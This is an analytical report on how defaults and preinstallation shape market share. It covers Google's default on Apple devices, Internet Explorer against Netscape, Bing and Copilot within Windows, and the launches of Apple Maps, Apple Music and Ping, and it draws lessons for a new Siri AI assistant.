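A default therefore wins a larger share of people than of searches. This may also help explain why Bing did better in the American experiment than in some of Mozilla's tests, since Allcott and colleagues weighted each person equally, however often they searched. The people who search the most are the most valuable to a service that wants to take queries from Google, and the hardest to keep by default alone.

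### Google's estimates for the iPhone

Apple's case depends mainly on phones, where parts of Allcott and colleagues' method wouldn't work. According to its internal files, Google projected in 2020 that if it were no longer the default on Apple devices, it would lose 60–80% of its queries on iOS, the iPhone's operating system, and between $28.2 billion and $32.7 billion in net revenue. In 2016 Google expected to recover 70% of the affected searches on Macs but only 30% on iOS, which suggests why phones matter so much.

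The projection looks high, although Google had no obvious reason to exaggerate in private. According to evidence at the trial, only 61.8% of mobile searches on Apple devices went through access points where Google was the default. The rest came through other routes, such as Google's own app. If that figure is right, Google could lose 80% of its iOS queries only if many people also stopped using those other routes. An earlier Google estimate put the default's share of iOS searches at 80%, but even at that share, Google would have to lose at least three-quarters of the searches made through the default to match the projection. Google may have been counting only those searches.

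People seem to pay little attention to the search engine on their phones. In a small Google study in 2015, researchers secretly changed the search engine on 26 people's iPhones from Google to Bing, and 12 didn't notice. Those who wanted to switch back could do so fairly easily but felt no great urgency. In 2020, another Google study found that more than half of American iPhone users were unsure which search engine Safari used. As on desktop computers, people seem to keep the default more because they don't think about it than because the setting is hard to change.

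Antonio Rangel, the US government's expert on defaults, gave the court a similar account. People search so often, and get results so quickly, that they form a habit around whichever search engine comes with the device, as long as its results are adequate. Rangel said that defaults are stronger on phones, partly because of the small screen, but weaker when the product is poor or when people strongly prefer a rival brand. A default is therefore less likely to move people who love Google than people who have no preference.

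*Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes an experiment that could replace projections with measurements. Nine of its fifteen conditions take place on iPhones. In one, participants run a small program that makes DuckDuckGo their default search engine, and in another they choose from a list that leaves out Google. The researchers collect participants' Safari histories and check later whether any change has lasted. They were still collecting data when they described the experiment.

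### What carries over to AI assistants

These studies all concern a search box that people were already using. If a browser company replaces Google with Bing, people keep typing into the same address bar, and Bing gets their queries without their having to decide anything. An assistant such as Siri AI gets those queries only if people choose to ask their questions somewhere else.

This difference is serious for Apple because Google is still the default in Safari. John Giannandrea, who led Apple's work on AI, testified in 2023 that Apple's devices received about 10 billion queries a week and that roughly 80% of them went into Safari. That left about 2 billion a week, or nearly 300 million a day, for Siri and Spotlight together. Better answers from Siri wouldn't automatically bring it any of Safari's queries, because the inattention that produced most of Bing's predicted gain would keep people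 with Google.

The evidence would apply much more directly if Apple sent Safari's searches to its own service, but that would put Google's payments at risk. The 60–80% in Google's projection is an estimate for that kind of change, so it is of little use for predicting the effect of a better assistant behind the iPhone's side button.

The effect of trying a product probably carries over better. People can't easily judge an assistant until they have asked it their own questions, and many iPhone owners may expect little of the new Siri because they remember the old one. If Apple gets them to try it and it is better than they expect, some should keep using it, as some people did with Bing.

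But a trial can also put people off. Allcott and colleagues assume in their model that experience never lowers people's opinion of the search engine they try. That suited their data on Google and Bing, but there is no reason to expect it to hold for a new assistant. Many people will also compare Siri with ChatGPT, which they may have used for years, so to keep them Siri must be good enough to make opening another app seem unnecessary.

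*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI chatbots, suggests that ChatGPT already has some of the benefits of a default without being one. Almost 72% of ChatGPT users said it was the first AI model they had tried. These people gave it an average satisfaction score of 4.16, 1.34 points higher than the score from people who had started with another chatbot. The survey doesn't show whether starting with ChatGPT made them like it. Dissatisfied early users may have left, and people who try several chatbots may be harder to please. Still, if early habits matter, Apple is trying to change people's existing habits as well as create new ones.

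People can also use an assistant without giving up their search engine. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) tracked American households' use of desktop computers as OpenAI extended ChatGPT's search feature to more users. The proportion of households visiting ChatGPT grew, but the proportion searching on Google stayed roughly the same. Those households might still have made fewer searches each. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, Google users had made about 98% of their searches on Google, so nearly every search Bing gained came from Google.

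Some economists think defaults will matter as much for AI as they did for search. Cooper, Fletcher, Gaynor and colleagues (2026), in *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae*, argue that AI companies entering search will need the same defaults, browser positions and preinstallation as any other rival to Google. They wrote the brief to support the US government's appeal for stronger measures against Google, and it doesn't test the effect of an AI default. Bhargava, Kramer and Wipusinawan (2025), in *preset defaults*, expect defaults to spread to chatbots but find their economic effects "quite nuanced". ChatGPT's growth without a default doesn't show how much use a default would add for a service that people like less.

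Researchers could test the effect of a default directly by randomly assigning which assistant answers when people press the assistant button on their phones, then recording what they ask that assistant, Google and ChatGPT for several months. One group would need a reminder to choose an assistant after the first few weeks. Without that group, researchers couldn't tell people who had come to prefer the new assistant from people who had never got round to changing it.

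## Why did Windows help Internet Explorer more than Bing?

Microsoft has used Windows to promote both its web browser and its search engine. Internet Explorer took less than three years to catch up with Netscape Navigator, the browser most people had been using. Bing and its predecessors have had a similar place in Windows for about two decades, but Bing has never had more than 12% of American searches.

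### How Internet Explorer caught up with Netscape

Netscape released Navigator in December 1994, and Microsoft followed with Internet Explorer in August 1995. Bill Gates, then Microsoft's CEO, wrote in a memo that Netscape had a 70% share of browser use, and the U.S. Department of Justice later quoted the memo in its case against the company. Gates was also worried about Windows, because if developers wrote programs that ran inside Navigator on any computer, people would have less reason to buy a PC with Windows.

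In November 1999 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia published findings of fact in *United States v. Microsoft*. They include these estimates of browser use:

| Date | Navigator | Internet Explorer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | Above 80% | About 5% | Microsoft's planning estimates |
| January 1997 | 77% | 20% | Advertisements displayed |
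| November 1997 | 55% | 36% | Microsoft's planning estimates |
| August 1998 | 48% | 49% | Advertisements displayed |

The figures in the second and fourth rows come from AdKnowledge, an advertising company that recorded which browsers displayed its customers' advertisements. Its 1998 figure slightly understates Internet Explorer's share because it missed many page views by subscribers to the online service AOL, most of whom used Microsoft's browser. Microsoft's economist, Richard Schmalensee, preferred a survey in which Navigator held steady at about 55% for much of 1997 while Internet Explorer gained from smaller browsers. Jackson gave the survey no weight, partly because many respondents had misunderstood the questions. According to *An Analysis of the Government's Economic Case in U.S. v. Microsoft*, including subscribers to online services lowers both companies' shares for 1996. Even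 without those subscribers, Microsoft had less than 10% early that year.

Internet Explorer did best among people who were new to the web. Microsoft's data showed that 57% of those who started using a browser in the second half of 1997 used Internet Explorer and 39% used Navigator, although Navigator still had more users overall. By February 1998 Internet Explorer had 62% of new internet connections.

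As a rough calculation, suppose that Internet Explorer had 20% of users in January 1997, that 62% of all newcomers chose it, and that nobody ever switched. For its share to reach 49% by August 1998, the total number of users would have had to grow about 3.2-fold. The web was growing so fast that this isn't absurd, and many existing users also got Internet Explorer when they replaced their PCs. Microsoft could therefore gain a great deal without persuading many people to give up Navigator.

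### What Microsoft stopped PC makers from doing

In the 1990s, Microsoft set out to control the two cheap ways to get a browser to people. One was to have it installed on new PCs, and the other was to bundle it with the software that internet access providers gave their customers.

The D.C. Circuit (2001), the federal appeals court that reviewed the case, agreed with Jackson that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. It held several of Microsoft's methods unlawful:

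- Microsoft's licences stopped PC makers from removing Internet Explorer's icon or its entry in the Start menu.
- PC makers couldn't change what happened when a customer first switched on a new PC. Many had used that moment to offer a choice of internet access providers, many of which supplied Navigator.
- PC makers couldn't promote another browser by altering the Windows desktop, for example with a larger icon.
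- Microsoft left Internet Explorer out of the Windows 98 tool for removing programs.
- It mixed the browser's code with the code of Windows, so that deleting the browser's files would cripple the operating system.

PC makers could still add Navigator, but doing so was expensive. Novices who saw two browsers might phone to ask which one to use, and support calls could cost a PC maker a lot. PC makers also had to test every extra program. In an e-mail that FindLaw quotes, Microsoft executive James Allchin wanted PC makers to ship Windows 98 widely "so that Netscape never gets a chance on these systems".

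PC makers accepted the restrictions because Windows had more than 95% of the market, which left them no practical alternative. Hewlett-Packard told Microsoft in 1997 that it would have chosen another supplier if it could. Apple doesn't need such contracts today because it makes its own phones.

The D.C. Circuit did allow Microsoft to stop PC makers from replacing the Windows desktop with their own interface that started automatically. It also let Microsoft override a user's choice of browser in some parts of Windows 98, because the government hadn't rebutted Microsoft's technical reasons. eWeek's *Microsofts Collateral Damage* lists exclusive dealing among the conduct that the appeals court condemned. Such deals with internet access providers mattered because they reached people whatever browser came with their PC.

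Jackson's *Conclusions of Law* (2000) held that building the browser into Windows was itself an unlawful tie. The appeals court sent that question back for another hearing, and the government then dropped it. The courts ruled against many of the things Microsoft did to keep the bundle intact, but never finally decided whether the bundle itself was illegal.

### Was it the browser or the bundle?

Internet Explorer was also getting better. Few people had wanted the early versions, even though they were also free. By late 1996 the average user couldn't see much difference between the latest versions of the two browsers, and Jackson thought Internet Explorer would probably not have risen as it did without this improvement.

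The timing of Internet Explorer's rise suggests that it didn't have to be better than Navigator. Its growth sped up after version 3, which was nearly as good as Navigator, and months before version 4, the first to win many head-to-head reviews. In 1998, an internal Microsoft review called version 4 "fundamentally not compelling", and a Microsoft presentation concluded that many customers saw no strong reason to switch between the two browsers.

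Jackson doubted that including the browser in Windows would have been enough without the other restrictions. PC makers could still have met demand for Navigator, which remained higher than demand for Internet Explorer well into 1998. But Microsoft took all these steps at about the same time, so Jackson had to judge their separate effects from documents and testimony.

Bresnahan and Yin (2010), in *Economic and Technical Drivers of Technology Choice*, used statistics to try to separate the effects of distribution and quality. They studied which brand of browser people used and whether they used its newest version. The version people used is a helpful check because it largely removes the effect of brand. If people mainly wanted a better browser, they should have moved to each new version soon after its release, whether or not they were buying a PC. They found that distribution with new PCs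 had a larger effect than technical improvement on both decisions. This supports Jackson's view that distribution mattered more than quality, though it doesn't separate the effect of the restrictive contracts from that of ordinary preinstallation.

The economist Benjamin Klein was more favourable to Microsoft. In *The Microsoft Case*, he argued that consumers benefited significantly when Microsoft gave the browser away, built it into Windows and paid online services to distribute it. Distribution could still have decided the outcome, since Klein was mainly disputing whether Microsoft had abused its power.

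By the early 2000s, Internet Explorer had more than 90% of browser use by most estimates. It later lost most of that to Firefox and especially Google's Chrome, although it still came with every copy of Windows. Bundling with Windows could make an adequate browser dominant while people were still starting to use the web, but it couldn't keep users from switching once an attractive alternative was easy to install.

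### MSN Search had the audience but no engine

Microsoft entered search in 1998, the year Google was founded, with MSN Search, which relied on another company's technology. The service had excellent distribution. *Monopoly Power on the Web* (Sheu and Carley, 2001) cites figures showing that MSN reached 35% of web users in June 2000, second to Yahoo's 47%. These figures count visits to any part of a website, including news and e-mail pages, so they overstate how many people were searching. They also leave out AOL.

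MSN and Yahoo were still growing while most of their competitors were shrinking. Sheu and Carley thought Yahoo was the most likely to dominate search, but that MSN or Netscape might instead. They mentioned that Google supposedly had the largest index, which covered about half of the web, but didn't name it among the likely winners.

In 2000, when the search market was still open, Microsoft had plenty of ways to reach people but no search engine of its own as good as Google. It didn't have its own search engine until 2005, and it renamed the service Live Search and then, in 2009, Bing. By then, 80% of American searches already went through Google, as the US District Court for the District of Columbia noted in the Google case.

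In 2005, Internet Explorer was the main way to reach Google, and Microsoft could choose the browser's default search engine. Google was concerned enough to write to Microsoft that year, arguing that most people never change a default and that many of the few who try get frustrated and give up. But a great many people went to Google anyway.

A lack of money doesn't seem to have been Bing's main obstacle. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company had invested nearly $100 billion in search over about two decades. In 2022 Microsoft earned $11.6 billion from search and news advertising, while Google earned more than $162 billion from search and a few related services.

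### A large share of a little-used browser

Edge, which replaced Internet Explorer as the browser in Windows, uses Bing by default. Bing has about 80% of searches in Edge, but its share falls quickly as one looks further away from Microsoft's own software. The court in the Google case gives these figures for the United States, mostly from around 2020:

| Where people search | Bing | Google |
|---|---|---|
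| Edge | About 80% | About 20% |
| All browsers on Windows | At most 20% | 80% |
| All desktop computers | At most 16% | 84% |
| Mobile devices | 1.3% | 94.9% |
| All devices | 5.5% | 89.2% |

The first two rows imply that Edge accounts for a small share of searches on Windows. Google's rivals together have 20% of those searches. If they have 80% of searches within Edge, Edge can't account for more than a quarter of the total, because 80% of a quarter is 20%. If some people also use Bing or DuckDuckGo in other browsers, its share must be smaller still.

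Most of the people who wanted Google had left for Chrome, where Google is the default. But Google already had 80% of Windows searches when Chrome launched in 2008, and that share hardly changed over the next decade, so Chrome did not create Google's lead. Before Chrome, people reached Google from inside Internet Explorer by changing a setting or visiting Google's website. Chrome made reaching Google easier and probably protected it from future changes to Microsoft's browser.

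The people who remained in Edge were therefore unusual. Some never thought about their search engine, some liked Microsoft's products, and others didn't mind Bing. Bing probably wouldn't keep 80% of searches if it became the default for everyone. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, only a third of the Google users who were paid to use Bing for two weeks chose to keep it.

Bing also attracts users where it isn't the default. Hu and colleagues recorded searches in Chrome and Firefox, where Google is normally the default, and found that 23.8% of them were on Bing. Only 11.2% of the participants preferred Bing, so those who did must have searched a great deal. Microsoft gives people points for using Bing that they can exchange for gift cards, which may especially appeal to members of survey panels.

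Phones hurt Bing even more than Chrome did. Searches more than doubled over about ten years and grew especially fast on phones, where Microsoft had no successful operating system and Windows gave it almost no influence. Google was the default on both iPhones and Android phones. According to the court, Microsoft had failed to anticipate mobile search and never won the distribution it needed to improve its mobile results.

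### Cortana and the chatbot in Bing

Microsoft tried to make more use of the Windows search box with Cortana, its voice assistant. It introduced Cortana on Windows phones in 2014 and added it to the Windows 10 taskbar in 2015. From 2016, Cortana sent web searches only to Bing and opened the results in Edge, even if the user had chosen another browser. This gave Microsoft an access point that Google couldn't buy or take over.

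Cortana didn't change how people searched. A person could open Chrome almost as quickly as the Cortana box, and people also used the box for tasks unrelated to the web, such as finding a file or starting a program. Microsoft separated Cortana from Windows search in 2019 and ended support for the Windows app in 2023.

By then Microsoft had given people a much better reason to try Bing. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and on 7 February 2023 Microsoft introduced a version of Bing with a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology. Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before.

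Microsoft had high expectations. Nadella told *The Verge* that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". Microsoft told investors that each percentage point it gained in search advertising would be worth $2 billion in revenue. For the investment to pay off, Microsoft needed people to move some of their searches to Bing, but it didn't need to beat Google.

Few people switched to Bing, even though Microsoft had one of the best language models and the default position on most of the world's desktop computers. Microsoft announced in March 2023 that Bing had passed 100 million daily users, but StatCounter put its worldwide share at about 3% in January and only 3.4% at the end of the year. In late 2026, Bing still sends websites only about 5% as many visitors as Google does.

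At first, people had to join a waiting list and use Edge to try the new Bing. After the chatbot gave some bizarre and hostile answers, Microsoft also limited each conversation to a few questions. But Bing's share still hardly moved after Microsoft removed the waiting list in May 2023.

### Copilot on the taskbar

Microsoft added an assistant called Copilot to Windows in September 2023 and soon gave Bing's chatbot the same name. It later put a Copilot key on new keyboards. Windows Latest's *Copilot for Windows* (2026) reports that the consumer app's daily users nearly tripled in the year to early 2026, and attributes the increase partly to preinstallation on Windows 11.

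Preinstallation probably helped, but it can't fully explain the growth, since Copilot had also come with Windows 11 the year before. More people had moved to Windows 11 in the meantime, and Copilot had improved. The growth rate also doesn't show how large the app is. Nadella didn't say how many people used it, and the last public figure, 100 million monthly users, covered all of Microsoft's consumer and business Copilots, according to TechSpot's *Satya Nadella argues that Microsoft's AI bet is paying off*.

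Windows runs on more than a billion devices, so Copilot would have reached fewer than one in ten even if all of those 100 million people had used the consumer version on Windows. The real proportion must have been lower, because the total includes people who used Copilot at work, on their phones or on the web. The consumer app could still be small even if it has tripled from a small base.

Copilot's more impressive numbers are for business customers. Microsoft had 15 million paid Copilot licences for work in January 2026. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* that this figure excluded consumer subscriptions. It later passed 30 million, according to UC Today's *Copilot's Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams*. An employer who buys these licences chooses the assistant for its staff, so they are weak evidence of whether people at home prefer Copilot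 to ChatGPT.

UC Today also reports a gap between the growth Nadella described and the level of use that the research firm Sensor Tower measured. In March 2026 Microsoft combined its consumer and business Copilot teams under one executive, Jacob Andreou, while Mustafa Suleyman, who had led Copilot, moved to developing models. The reorganisation is some evidence that Microsoft was dissatisfied with its consumer assistant.

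### Which explanation fits?

Windows helped Internet Explorer more than Bing in large part because switching browsers was harder than switching search engines. People whose PCs didn't already have Navigator had to download a large program over a slow phone line or get a copy from someone else. Microsoft could put more people in that position by discouraging PC makers and internet access providers from supplying Navigator. Bing users could switch to Google just by typing its address. Google's steady 80% share on Windows, first through Internet Explorer and then through Chrome, is the best evidence that many people did.

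Microsoft also had less freedom to make switching harder by the time it had its own search engine. Its settlement with the US government, which a court approved in 2002, limited what it could demand of PC makers until 2011. So it couldn't easily have repeated its campaign against Netscape, even if similar methods would have worked against a website.

Timing also mattered, because distribution helped Microsoft only when it had a good enough product before people's habits formed. Internet Explorer was about as good as Navigator within two years of Navigator's release, while millions of people were still choosing their first browser. In search, MSN had a large audience in 2000, before most people had settled on Google, but Microsoft rented its search technology for seven years before replacing it with its own. By then, many people were used to Google.

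Quality is a weaker explanation for Bing's position on desktop computers, where the court found that Bing was close to Google and better for some kinds of search. When Google tested popular queries in 2017, Bing's first result appeared sooner than Google's 98% of the time. A small improvement in Bing wouldn't have changed much, because many people never compare the two. Hu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people switched search engines in only 4% of search sessions.

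In 2020, Google tested how much its users cared about quality by making its search results worse for about three months. The drop in quality was about twice what removing all of Wikipedia from its index would have caused, yet search revenue fell by less than 1%. A Google executive warned that a much larger decline might drive people away, but it seems that Google could lose much of its lead over Bing without losing many users. The most common search on Bing is for "google.com", and Google's reputation probably protects it more than the current difference in results.

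Quality does help explain Bing's weakness on phones, where the court found a larger gap in quality. Google's greater supply of search data may be part of the reason. Google received 19 times as many mobile searches as all its American rivals combined, and nine times as many across all devices. In a sample of 3.7 million different queries, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. Bing's small size also made some companies less willing to work with it, and one online travel company refused to share its information with Bing.

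People disagree about how much the extra data improves Google's results. Edward Fox, an expert witness for Google, retrained its ranking systems on about as much data as Bing had and concluded that data accounted for only 2.9% of the difference in quality. The court gave this little weight, partly because Google kept collecting and storing so much data at great expense. Allcott and colleagues' estimate of the benefit was also small. Since Bing's results were nearly as good as Google's on desktop computers with far fewer searches, a shortage of data can't be the main reason so few people used Bing there. The shortage probably did more to keep Bing behind on phones, after Microsoft had missed the start of that market.

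The AI version of Bing is a harder case for all four explanations. Microsoft launched it only ten weeks after ChatGPT, so people had had little time to form a habit. It had a model at least as good as ChatGPT's, an existing web index and a place in Windows. But people who wanted a chatbot could go straight to ChatGPT, which was already famous, just as they had gone straight to Google from Internet Explorer. ChatGPT then grew much faster than Bing without an operating system of its own. The default in Edge helped Bing when people searched out of habit, but using a chatbot was new, so people had to make a deliberate choice, and most chose a chatbot other than Bing.

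## How did Apple's late entries into maps and music fare?

Apple has entered several markets years after other companies, relying on its own devices to find users. In 2012 it replaced Google Maps with Apple Maps as the iPhone's built-in map. Apple Maps was poor but reached a huge audience within days. Apple Music, launched in 2015, grew more slowly and never caught up with Spotify. Apple's social network for music fans, Ping, closed after two years.

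### The iPhone loses Google Maps

Apple designed the Maps app on the first iPhones, but the maps came from Google. By 2012, Google offered spoken turn-by-turn directions on Android phones but not on iPhones. Fox Business' *Apple Isn't Giving Up on Maps* traces Apple's decision to make its own map to this missing feature. Apple bought three small mapping companies and licensed data from the Dutch navigation company TomTom, the volunteer-maintained map OpenStreetMap, and others.

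In September 2012 Apple released its own map in iOS 6, and the update removed Google's map from every iPhone that installed it. Apple's map had missing streets, wrong addresses, distorted landmarks and no public transport directions. Digital Trends reports that only "dozens of people" had worked on it, while Google had hundreds of engineers and thousands of data specialists. Eddy Cue, who ran Apple's internet services, later admitted that the company had badly underestimated the job. In TechRadar's *Apple admits to being 'embarrassed' by early Maps*, he recalls the company thinking that the roads and restaurants were already known, so it couldn't be that hard.

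Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, published a letter of apology within days and recommended that people use competitors' maps in the meantime, as Ortutay (2012) reports in *Apple CEO on maps*. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Apple apologizes for botched iPhone 5 maps app* also quotes Cook's figures for the new map's use. In just over a week, more than 100 million devices were using it, and their owners had searched for nearly half a billion places. This is about five searches per device, or more than 50 million a day in total.

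Hardly any of these people had chosen Apple's map. They had opened the same app as before and found a different map inside. Google Maps still worked in the phone's browser, but Google had no iPhone maps app of its own until December. People also had little to lose by changing maps, since most had at most a few addresses saved with Google and didn't need their friends to use the same map.

### How many users did Google Maps lose?

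The audience-measurement firm comScore estimated how many Americans used each map on their phones at least once a month. These figures come from Computerworld's *Once-pilloried Apple Maps gets the last laugh* (2013):

| Month | Google Maps, iPhone and Android | Apple Maps, iPhone only |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | 81 million | – |
| December 2012 | 74.6 million | – |
| July 2013 | 61.1 million | 36.9 million |
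| September 2013 | 58.8 million | 35 million |

A year after the apology, 58% of American iPhone owners were using Apple Maps, and Google Maps had lost 22 million users. Ezra Gottheil, an analyst at Technology Business Research, thought that most people aren't looking for the best product, and that users had stayed with Apple Maps because it was already on the phone and by then worked well enough.

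Apple can't be credited with all of Google's loss. comScore didn't publish separate Google Maps figures for the iPhone, and about 16 million of the 22 million users were lost after December, when iPhone owners could download Google's app again. Use probably fell on Android too, where Apple's map wasn't available. In September 2012, 78% of all iPhone and Android owners used Google Maps. At that rate, Android owners alone would have made up about 60 million users a year later, which is more than Google's total on both kinds of phone. Search Engine Land (2013) warned against blaming Apple Maps for the later decline without more information.

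The earlier decline is easier to explain. comScore analyst Andrew Lipsman attributed a drop in October 2012 to Apple's switch and saw Google recovering once its app was back, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook zooms past Google Maps to become the most used phone app* (2013). Apple clearly took millions of users from Google, but the published data can't show exactly how many.

### Seven years to make a good map

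Apple entered the market quickly by licensing map data, but this made mistakes hard to fix. In about 2014, it decided to collect its own data and sent out vans with cameras and sensors to record the roads. Cue told TechCrunch in 2018, according to 9to5Mac, that this would let Apple correct errors and add roadworks much faster.

Apple (2020) announced in January that the new map covered the whole United States, more than seven years after the original launch, and that Europe would follow. A few months earlier, Apple had told Congress that it had spent "billions of dollars" on Maps since 2012, Business Insider reports. Apple didn't give a more exact figure, but even this one suggests how expensive it can be to catch up with Google, which had started its map seven years before Apple.

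All this work doesn't seem to have won Apple a larger share of iPhone owners. *How Many People Use Google Maps Compared to Apple Maps?* (O'Beirne, 2021) estimated that between 54% and 58% of American adults with iPhones used Apple Maps each month, about the same as in September 2013. O'Beirne, a cartographer who once worked on Apple Maps, inferred this from comScore's list of the 15 most popular apps. Apple Maps was no longer on the list, so its audience had to be smaller than the 15th app's, and O'Beirne assumed that it hadn't shrunk since 2017. It may have shrunk, because a comScore survey for Facebook implied that Apple Maps had fewer than 43.7 million American users in November 2020, which would be under 40% of iPhone owners. However, Apple disputes the survey's method, and people were travelling less during the pandemic.

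Rebuilding the map may still have been worthwhile, because more people might have left if Apple hadn't improved it. But Apple apparently won most of its share through its position on the phone, while the map was at its worst, and then spent billions of dollars to keep that share.

### Apple Maps today

Google Maps recovered after Apple replaced it as the iPhone's built-in map. It had a billion users worldwide in June 2012, lost perhaps 300 million of them in the switch, and was back to a billion by 2015. O'Beirne estimated that Apple Maps had between 200 million and 600 million users in 2021, and concluded that Google Maps had at least twice as many and possibly nine times as many.

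Apple's own claims have sometimes been more favorable. In 2015 it said that people used Apple Maps 3.5 times as much as the next most popular map app on its devices, yet it later told Congress that it had no usage data for other companies' apps. The figure may be correct if it counts requests rather than people, because tapping an address in a message opens Apple Maps. It may also cover worldwide use, and the leading rival varies by country.

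In November 2025, Apple notified the European Commission that Apple Maps had passed the size thresholds in the Digital Markets Act, one of which is 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission receives notifications from Apple under the Digital Markets Act*, 2025). The Commission still decided not to regulate Apple Maps as an important gateway between businesses and customers, partly because of its "relatively low overall usage rate in the EU" (*Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated*, 2026). The EU has regulated Google Maps as a gateway since 2023.

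In the US, 75% of consumers frequently use Google Maps to find information about local businesses and 31% use Apple Maps, according to a Rio SEO survey cited in EMARKETER's *Apple Maps ads could capture high-intent local searches*. If the survey included Android owners, who can't install Apple's app, the share of iPhone owners who use Apple Maps this way must be higher than 31%.

Apple began selling ads in Maps in August 2026, nearly 14 years after the app's launch. According to PPC Land (2026), Apple told advertisers that Americans and Canadians had made more than a billion relevant searches for businesses each month in 2025. Many of these people could have typed "pharmacy near me" into Google instead, so Apple has probably been taking some ordinary searches from Google for years, even though it has no general search engine.

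### Apple Music never caught Spotify

Apple already sold more music downloads than anyone else when people began paying for streaming. In 2014 it paid $3 billion for Beats, which made headphones and ran a small streaming service. It launched Apple Music in June 2015, when Spotify had about 20 million paying subscribers. Apple put the service in the Music app on every iPhone and offered a three-month free trial. Reviewers complained that the app was confusing, but the catalogue was about as good as Spotify's because record companies licensed mostly the same songs to both.

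The figures below for early 2016 and for 2018 and 2019 come from the companies or from press reports of the companies' figures. The figures for 2020 and 2025 are MIDiA Research's estimates of each service's market share multiplied by the total number of subscribers.

| Date | Apple Music | Spotify | Apple Music as a proportion of Spotify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 11 million | 30 million | 37% |
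| Late 2018 | 43.5 million | 87 million | 50% |
| Early 2019 | 50 million | 96 million | 52% |
| End of 2020 | 87 million | 153 million | 57% |
| End of 2025 | 116 million | 289 million | 40% |

*Spotify Sees 40% Surge in Paid Subscriptions* (Morris, 2018) and *Spotify Trounces Apple Music in Competition for Streaming Music Service Paid Subscribers* (Newcomb, 2019) give subscriber figures for 2018 and 2019. Apple hasn't published a subscriber count for Apple Music since 2019, when it reported 60 million. Spotify had 306 million premium subscribers by autumn 2026 (Cobb, 2026, *Spotify Hits 306 Million Premium Subscribers as Revenue Grows 16%*).

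Apple Music slowly gained on Spotify for about five years, then fell back. Music Business Worldwide's *The music industry is closing in on a billion global subscribers* (2026) cites MIDiA estimates that Apple Music's share of the world's music subscribers fell from 18.4% in 2020 to 12.6% in 2025. The market gained about 449 million subscribers in that time. Apple Music won about 29 million of them, or 6.5%, while Spotify won roughly 30%. Spotify's overall share barely changed, from 32.3% to 31.4%, according to Barrett Media.

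Geography explains part of Apple's decline. More than 70% of new subscribers in each of those years came from Latin America, Asia and other regions outside North America and Europe, and in many of those countries few people own iPhones. But Apple has also done badly in Europe, where iPhones are common. Spotify accounted for 85% of the subscribers that streaming services added there in 2025.

Being built in helped Apple Music much less than it helped Apple Maps. Apple World Today reports that when Apple Music had 45 million subscribers, the investment firm Loup Ventures estimated that they made up only 6% of iPhone users. iPhone owners had to pay for Apple Music, while Spotify offered a free version with advertisements. Spotify also stayed available on the iPhone, although it complained about Apple's App Store fees and rules. Spotify users had playlists, friends to share them with and years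 of listening history that improved their recommendations, and Apple couldn't transfer any of this to its own service through an iPhone software update.

### Ping had an audience but no friends

Apple introduced Ping in September 2010 as part of iTunes, its program for buying and playing music. People could follow artists and friends to see what they were buying and which concerts they planned to attend. Apple had about 160 million iTunes accounts at the time. More than a million people joined Ping within 48 hours, which Apple said was a third of those who had downloaded the new version of iTunes.

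A third is an excellent trial rate for a new service, slightly above the 30% assumed earlier in the rough estimate of how many queries a new Siri could win. But people who joined Ping found few of their friends there. Apple had planned to let them find friends through Facebook, but the two companies couldn't agree on terms, and Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, called Facebook's demands "onerous". Apple added a connection to Twitter two months later, but it didn't save the service.

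Ping also gave people little to do. Its pages were full of links to buy songs, and fans could already follow their favourite musicians on Facebook and Twitter. Cook said in May 2012 that customers had "voted" against it, and Apple closed it that September, the same month it launched its map. It then built Facebook and Twitter into iTunes. Apple had built Ping's software itself, but it could not build or license the user base that makes a social network useful.

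### What research on platform owners adds

Economists have studied many entries by platform owners besides these three, mostly to learn how they affect the owner's partners. In *Competing with Complementors*, Zhu and Liu (2018) recorded more than 160,000 products that independent sellers offered on Amazon. Ten months later, Amazon had begun to sell about 3% of them itself. It mainly picked popular products with good reviews and tended to avoid those that needed a lot of work from the seller. Shipping costs fell and demand rose for the products it picked, but the affected sellers became less inclined to expand on Amazon.

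If other platform owners choose which markets to enter as carefully as Amazon did, their record will look better than it would in markets picked at random. Search has the popularity that attracted Amazon, but it also needs the kind of continuous work that deterred Amazon. The comparison is limited because Amazon can sell the same toaster as other retailers, whereas Apple would have to produce its own search results or license another company's.

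In *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses*, Wen and Zhu (2019) compared changes in Android apps that Google seemed likely to compete with to changes in apps that faced no such threat. Developers put less work into improving the threatened apps, raised their prices, and then moved their effort to other apps. A platform owner can evidently weaken small competitors before it releases a competing app.

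Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2018) found the opposite in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* After Google launched Google Photos in 2015, developers of competing photography apps became 9.6% more likely to release major updates than developers of similar apps in other categories. Google's entry seems to have drawn attention to photo apps, which gave developers a reason to improve theirs. OpenAI and Google would probably also respond to Apple by improving their products, because neither can easily give up on answering questions. That would make it harder for Apple to keep the users it won.

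### Comparing the three

| | Time to scale | Quality at launch | Cost | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Maps | 100 million devices in just over a week | Poor | Billions of dollars | Used by perhaps half of American iPhone owners, well behind Google worldwide |
| Apple Music | More than three years to reach 50 million subscribers | Good catalogue, confusing app | $3 billion for Beats, plus royalties | 12.6% of subscribers worldwide, less than half of Spotify's share |
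| Ping | One million members in two days | Weak, with few friends to follow | Not published, probably small | Closed after two years |

Apple Maps grew fastest because Apple replaced something people were already using. The equivalent in search would be to redirect Safari's queries. Siri AI is more like Apple Music, because people have to decide to use it. But people can try Siri AI without paying a monthly fee, so Apple Music's 6% is probably too pessimistic a guide.

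Apple Maps is also the best evidence that Apple can take a lasting share from Google with a worse product. But Google Maps was not in the App Store for the first three months, and it held no personal history that people would miss. ChatGPT is already on many iPhones, and some users have years of conversations in it. If they switched, they would lose something closer to a Spotify library than a few saved addresses.

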